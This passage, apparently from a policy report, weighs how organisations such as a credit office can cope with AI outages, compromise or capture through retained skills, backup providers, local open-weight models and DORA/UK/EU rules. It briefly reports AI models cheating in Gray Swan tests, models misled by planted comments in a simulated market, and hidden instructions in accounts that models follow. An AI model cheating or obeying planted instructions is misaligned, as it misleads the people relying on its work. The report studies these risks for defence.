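Practice is worthwhile if AI is unavailable at least about 3% of the time, or 11 days a year. Ordinary outages probably add up to less than that. Claude's API was down for roughly 20 hours over 90 days in early 2026, and at least 15 of those hours would have had to fall within the office's 40-hour weeks for practice to be worthwhile.

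A long interruption changes the result. Practice brings a gain of 16 units in a year when the office is without AI for six months, and a loss of 1 unit in a year with no interruption. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a six-month interruption in a given year is more than about 1 in 17. This estimate overstates the benefit of practice, because analysts who had never practised would improve during the six months. If they improved steadily from 47 back to 80, the gain would be only about 8 units, and the threshold would be about 1 in 9. No one has good figures on how likely such a long interruption is, and an office that could switch to another AI provider would face a much smaller risk.

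The result also depends on how fast skills fade. If unaided output fell by 2% a year, it would drop only to 72 after five years, and AI would have to be unavailable for about 11% of the time, or 40 days a year. The 5% figure for practice is also an assumption and may be too low. Aviation regulators haven't found an equivalent figure for pilots.

#### The value of catching errors

Practice may be worth more if it also helps analysts catch wrong answers. In the earlier example, 40 of every 1,000 reports were wrong because the analysts caught only a fifth of the AI's 50 errors. If practice raised that share to two-fifths, only about 30 would be wrong. The office would lose ten reports to practice time but send out about ten fewer wrong ones. Practice would then be worthwhile even without outages if a wrong report did more damage than a missing one, as it usually would for a bank deciding on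 a large loan.

This benefit shrinks as AI improves. If the AI were wrong on only ten reports in 1,000, the same practice would prevent about two wrong reports, and each would have to do five times as much damage as a missing one for the practice to be worthwhile. The benefit could grow if someone tampered with the system and aimed its errors at the largest loans. Nobody has shown that practising unaided work doubles the share of errors people catch, or even raises it. O'Donnell believes that learning to navigate by hand helps officers notice when a screen looks wrong, but he has no experiment to show it, and the pilots who had practised for instrument failures did no better.

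### Which skills are worth keeping?

The office doesn't need to preserve every skill that AI has replaced. It could let analysts become slow at drafting and formatting, and spend the practice time on three abilities it would need in almost any failure:

- **Checking:** an analyst should be able to trace a conclusion back to the original accounts, compare it with an independent source and explain why it is wrong. Casner and colleagues' pilots mostly noticed faults but often failed to take the next step.
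- **Setting priorities:** someone has to decide which loans can wait. With the AI down, the office might have time for four reports a day and requests for ten.
- **Restarting:** staff need to know how to disconnect a faulty system, find the last reports they can trust and get work moving again. After a silent failure, they also have to decide how far back to recheck.

Analysts probably still need to write a few complete reports by hand. Bainbridge argued that people understand a process by working with it and seeing the results, and that they don't retain theory taught without practical exercises. It is an open question whether an analyst can learn to check reports without ever writing one, and the answer matters for offices that no longer give trainees any drafting.

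The pocket calculator is the strongest counterexample to the case for maintaining fallback skills. Few people practise long division in case calculators stop working, and doing so would be a waste of time. If AI becomes as reliable, cheap and widely available as calculators, unaided analysis could become a hobby, as celestial navigation is for some yacht owners.

This argument is probably right for much routine work. But calculators are easy to replace, and no company or government can change the answers given by a calculator in someone's desk. People also still learn enough arithmetic to notice when a restaurant bill is far too high. Similarly, a credit analyst could learn to judge from a company's debts and income roughly what a report should conclude. That takes far less practice than writing every report by hand, and she would use the skill even when the AI seemed to be working perfectly.

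## Redundancy, exit and regulation

Besides keeping up their own skills, people can prepare for the loss of an AI system by arranging a backup. A second provider prevents most of the downtime from ordinary outages. It helps much less when failures share a cause, and different models often make the same mistakes. European banks must already plan how they would leave an important technology supplier, but schools, most small businesses and people who use a chatbot at home have no comparable protection.

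### How much a second provider helps

Suppose the credit office has accounts with two AI providers, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Claude's API had roughly that much downtime in early 2026. If the two providers fail independently, both are down at the same time for 1% of 1% of the year, or about 0.9 hours.

Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from causes that stop both at once, such as a fault at a company that carries traffic for both. If *p* is the share of time each provider is down and *c* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, both are down for this fraction of the year:

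*c* × *p* + ((1 − *c*) × *p*)²

The first part covers shared failures and is a tenth of 1%, or 0.1% of the year. The second part covers separate failures that happen to overlap and is 0.9% of 0.9%, or 0.0081%. Together they come to about 9.5 hours a year.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Hours a year with both providers down |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
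| 25% | 22.4 |
| 50% | 44.0 |

Even if the two providers share a tenth of their failures, adding the second cuts the office's downtime by almost 90%, to 9.5 hours. Shared failures cause nearly all of that remaining downtime, so a third provider with the same weakness would save less than one hour more. The office would do better to replace its second provider with one that shares only 5% of its failures with the first, which would save more than four hours.

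A standby account can cost almost nothing if the provider charges by use. Most of the cost comes from adapting instructions, reconnecting the bank's software and testing the results, which took the US military months when it stopped using Claude. An office that has done none of this work can't use the standby account as a fallback.

#### Why customers can't work out the shared part

The office could try to estimate the common-cause share by counting how often its two providers have failed together. If each has ten serious outages a year and the true share is 10%, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that a year passes without a shared outage. A year without one is therefore weak evidence that the providers are independent. The outage record also goes out of date when a provider changes its suppliers, as Anthropic did when it leased the Memphis data centre. When outages coincide, the companies may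 not explain why.

The office needs to know which data centres, cloud companies and network suppliers each provider uses, and roughly how much of the service depends on each. Providers have some good reasons to keep this confidential, because a list of critical sites would help attackers and could reveal a company's costs and plans to competitors. Providers could give the full list to a regulator, which could then tell customers how much two services overlap without naming the sites.

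EU financial regulators already do something similar for ordinary technology. Banks must keep registers of their technology contracts, and regulators used these to identify the suppliers the whole sector depends on, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* notes that British financial firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027. Nobody collects such information for AI customers in general.

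### Different models can make the same mistakes

The office could also use its second provider to check the first, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes, and often they don't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that, when several got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

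As in the earlier example of investors with correlated errors, extra advisers add little if they make the same mistakes. By a formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), *n* advisers whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because good forecasters are all surprised by the same unlikely events. The figures for people also come from other research.

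Averages like these can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on 3.3% of questions, while the average correlation between pairs of models implied only 0.11%. The gap remained when the researchers included just one model per developer. The 3.3% is only 16 of 480 questions, and a few faulty answer keys could explain part of the gap, although the researchers had regraded the answers. The result still suggests that models agree most on the questions that are hardest for them, where the office most needs a second opinion.

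#### Do models become more alike as they improve?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade a share in 64 situations, which varied in the gap between the share's price and its true value, how the price had been moving and what analysts were saying. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained. The remainder was more similar between more capable models. Averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010, so its typical size would fall by about 30%.

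The team then simulated a market in which AI models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received an accurate estimate of the share's value, adding more of them kept the price closer to that value. In another version, every model read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

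This is a good demonstration that one piece of false information can mislead many AI systems at once, but it is weaker evidence that better models reason more alike. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, most of them small or old. Weaker models may also have answered more erratically, which would lower the correlation between them even if their reasoning were just as similar. Each simulated market contained copies of a single model, so we can't tell whether a mixture would have done better. But the comments misled all three models tested, so mixing them would probably not have helped much.

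A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), supports the main claim. It covered more than 350 models, according to Ross and colleagues. It found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, and that models from the same developer agreed more. Ross and colleagues found no clear effect of sharing a developer, but at most four of their 21 pairs shared one, so they could easily have missed an effect. Choosing a second model from a different company is still sensible.

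Customers can go further and choose models whose past answers differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on ten sets of questions and found that groups of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on every set. The improvement was usually small, such as about 0.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on one standard test. The largest was 4.3 fewer per 100, on a very hard test where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer.

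When two models disagree, people know which answers to check, even if they don't yet know which model is right. Suppose the office's main model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 companies, a second model is also wrong about 50, and 25 of their errors are the same. The models will disagree about roughly 50 companies. If the analysts recheck those reports properly, they will find about 25 of the main model's errors, compared with the ten they would catch if they noticed only a fifth. The other 25 will go out in reports that both models agree on, and that agreement may make everyone more confident in them.

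Comparing two models also gives the office some protection against tampering with one of them, but none if a company has hidden instructions in its accounts and both models follow them.

### Running an open-weight model locally

An open-weight model on the office's own computer would keep working if every AI company cut the office off. It would probably do worse work than the best hosted models, but the gap depends on the task. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) compared groups of eight trading agents. Kimi K3, from a Chinese developer that has published the files of its earlier Kimi models, came between two leading American models:

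| Model | Average return, first test | Average return, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Trading results are noisy. In the first test, one Kimi agent lost 15.7% and another gained 25.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the second test mainly because six of its eight agents never staked any money. Good returns don't show that a model can write a reliable credit report. The open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests also cheated far more often than the best closed ones.

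Smaller models are much easier to run. The system described in *Model Capability Dominates* solved competition mathematics problems with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips. The office might therefore choose a small model that can handle its most urgent reports and leave the rest until the main system is back.

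A local model is worth more to an office whose analysts have lost the skills to work without AI. Suppose a machine to run the model and the staff time to maintain it cost $50,000 a year, and the office earns $2 million a year with AI. If its analysts could produce 80% as much without AI, a six-month interruption would cost $200,000. The machine would be worth buying only if the chance of such an interruption in a given year was more than 1 in 4, even if the local model fully replaced the hosted one. If the analysts had lost their skills and could produce only 47% as much, the interruption would cost $530,000 and the threshold would be about 1 in 11.

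The office could save money by keeping a copy of the model's files and renting a computer only for a yearly test and in an emergency. This would protect it if its AI provider withdraws, but not if a general shortage leaves no computers to rent.

#### What if someone has tampered with the files?

A local model can't change unless the office changes it, so a provider can't slant its answers later. The office can check that its copy matches the one the developer published, which would expose tampering in transit. But the published model may itself have a hidden fault, and the office won't receive a fix automatically. Nobody reported DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write insecure code until about ten months after its release.

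The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes the same trade-off in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026): open-source models reduce lock-in to a supplier but may bring security and data problems. The FSB also warns that people use "open source" for everything from models with published training code to ones with restrictive licences. The office should therefore check, before an emergency, that its licence allows commercial use.

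### National AI systems

*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, November 2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. High-materiality systems are the ones that matter most to the firms, and much of the third-party AI in them presumably comes from abroad. Some governments want national AI systems to reduce this reliance on foreign AI.

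A national AI system mainly protects a country's people and institutions from foreign governments and companies. It would have helped a foreign customer who lost Claude Fable 5 because of the American export directive, but not the American agencies that lost Claude in February 2026 on their own President's order. Similarly, China's domestic chatbots do not protect people there from their own government's limits on answers.

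People would be better protected from their own government if an independent body ran the national AI system, published the system's instructions and let outsiders test it. They would also need to remain free to use foreign and open-weight models. Otherwise, a single system would serve every school, court and tax office, so one fault could make them all fail together, and the system would be an attractive target for tampering.

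The cost of a national AI system depends on how ambitious it is. Anthropic's Memphis lease alone costs $15 billion a year, which few governments could match. Running published models on domestic computers would cost far less and would still protect a country against being cut off from foreign AI. Most countries would have to import the chips, so a long embargo could gradually degrade the system, but it wouldn't shut the system down immediately.

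According to Wraight, the industry body techUK argues that sovereignty depends on control and choice. These are better aims than building everything at home. A country whose agencies can switch between several suppliers and run one adequate model themselves may be safer than a country that relies on a single national champion.

### What the rules require

| Rules | Main duty | Do they reach AI developers? |
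|---|---|---|
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms must plan and test how to leave important technology suppliers | Through customers' contracts; regulators have not yet put any specialist AI developer under direct oversight |
| UK regime for critical third parties | Suppliers named by the Treasury must manage risks to the services that finance depends on | No specialist developer so far |
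| FSB's draft sound practices | None; they are suggestions to financial institutions | Only through their customers |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must test and secure them and report serious incidents | Yes |

#### The EU's exit plans

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function (text on EUR-Lex). A firm must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan. The strategy must allow for a service getting worse as well as failing completely, so in principle it covers an AI system that starts giving worse answers.

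Before signing such a contract, a firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one, and it must look at long chains of subcontractors. These are the right questions for finding common causes of failure, but firms may not get good enough answers. For example, the contract has to state the "regions or countries" where the service runs, but a firm can't tell from this that two AI providers rent space in the same building.

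These duties apply to a bank that uses ChatGPT or Claude for important work. A separate part of the law covers direct oversight of suppliers. Under it, regulators designated 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria for designation eventually, but gave no timetable. Some AI companies had expressed interest in being designated, which DORA allows them to request.

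Regulators have limited powers over designated suppliers. They can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. They can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to provide information, submit to an inspection or report on what it has done. The fines can run for no more than six months, so they total at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover. Regulators cannot impose these fines on a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts, but this would cause the interruption the law is meant to prevent. DORA therefore requires them to weigh that risk and give banks time to adjust. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, add that regulators may still have limited control over American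 cloud companies.

#### Britain's critical third parties

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. By early December, the Treasury had not designated any specialist AI developer.

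Regulators can set binding rules for these suppliers. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists requirements for scenario tests, incident reports to regulators and affected firms, self-assessments and outside expert reviews. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, and that those firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans. The regime might cover an AI model that a bank reaches through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, if regulators treat the model as part of a critical service. The regime is designed to keep services running and does little to address whether their answers are slanted.

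#### International advice and American proposals

The FSB's draft comes closest to addressing dependence on AI for reasoning. For the most important uses, it suggests that exit strategies include another AI supplier or the ability to carry on "manually". It recommends joint tests with suppliers and suggests asking them how they would cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy. If a supplier won't disclose enough, a bank should test the system more, confine it to less important work, supervise it more closely or decline to use it.

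This advice is sensible but voluntary. The FSB published it for consultation in June 2026 and says it does not intend to set an international standard. Regulators also lack the information to see where the sector is most exposed. FSB (2025) described their monitoring of AI as at an early stage, partly because of gaps in the data.

In September 2026, American regulators proposed closer supervision of the companies that run banks' core systems, saying that these suppliers sometimes tell banks very little (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026). In November, they extended the comment period on proposed guidance about managing outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

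#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more with compromise and misaligned models than with outages. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect them against tampering and report serious incidents. Developers must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act contains no general duty to keep a model available or to help customers leave.

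The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including some used in education, hiring and essential services. People must be able to oversee and override such a system, and its developer must warn them about the tendency to rely on it too much. The system must also withstand errors and attempts to corrupt its training data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules. The rules cover AI that assesses whether an individual can repay a loan, but not AI that assesses whether a company can, so they probably wouldn't apply to the credit office's system.

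### People the rules leave out

DORA lists the institutions it covers, including banks, insurers and credit rating agencies. It may not cover an independent office that writes private reports for one bank, and it does not cover schools, shops, law firms or people with a personal ChatGPT account. A separate EU directive on cybersecurity requires hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations to plan for disruption, but most small firms are exempt.

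Applying DORA to a primary school would make little sense, because the school has no lawyers to negotiate inspection rights with OpenAI. Providers could protect such customers more cheaply by giving several months' notice before withdrawing a model, letting people download their files and instructions in a usable format, and publicly explaining every major outage. Notice would have helped ChatGPT users who lost GPT-4o overnight in August 2025, but not those affected when a government ordered an immediate cut-off.

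### Which remedy suits which failure?

| Remedy | Outage | Compromise | Capture | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider on standby | Helps, except with shared causes | Helps once someone notices | Helps if the second provider is outside the same control | Adapting and testing work on both systems |
| Second model as a checker | No help by itself | Catches some tampering with one model | May reveal one provider's slant | Extra AI use and rechecking |
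| Local open-weight model | Helps | Stops later changes, but not faults already in the files | Protects access, but not against a slant in the files | A machine and staff, or a yearly test on rented computers |
| National system | Helps if its infrastructure is separate | Depends on who can inspect it | Protects against foreign control, but not domestic control | Public money, up to billions a year |
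| Disclosure of suppliers | Helps customers avoid shared causes | Helps trace who else is affected | Shows who could cut off the service | Some loss of secrecy and security |
| Tested exit plan | Helps in long outages | Helps once someone notices | Helps people leave | Staff time and output lost in tests |
| Direct oversight of suppliers | Should make outages rarer | May improve security | Little help, and may give governments more leverage | Fees from suppliers, who may pass them on |

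The credit office could afford the standby provider, the exit plan and a stored copy of an open-weight model. All three would help it leave a compromised or captured system, but only after someone had discovered the problem. Of the remedies the office could use on its own, only comparing two models might reveal a silent failure. The comparison works best on the reports where an error would cost the bank most.
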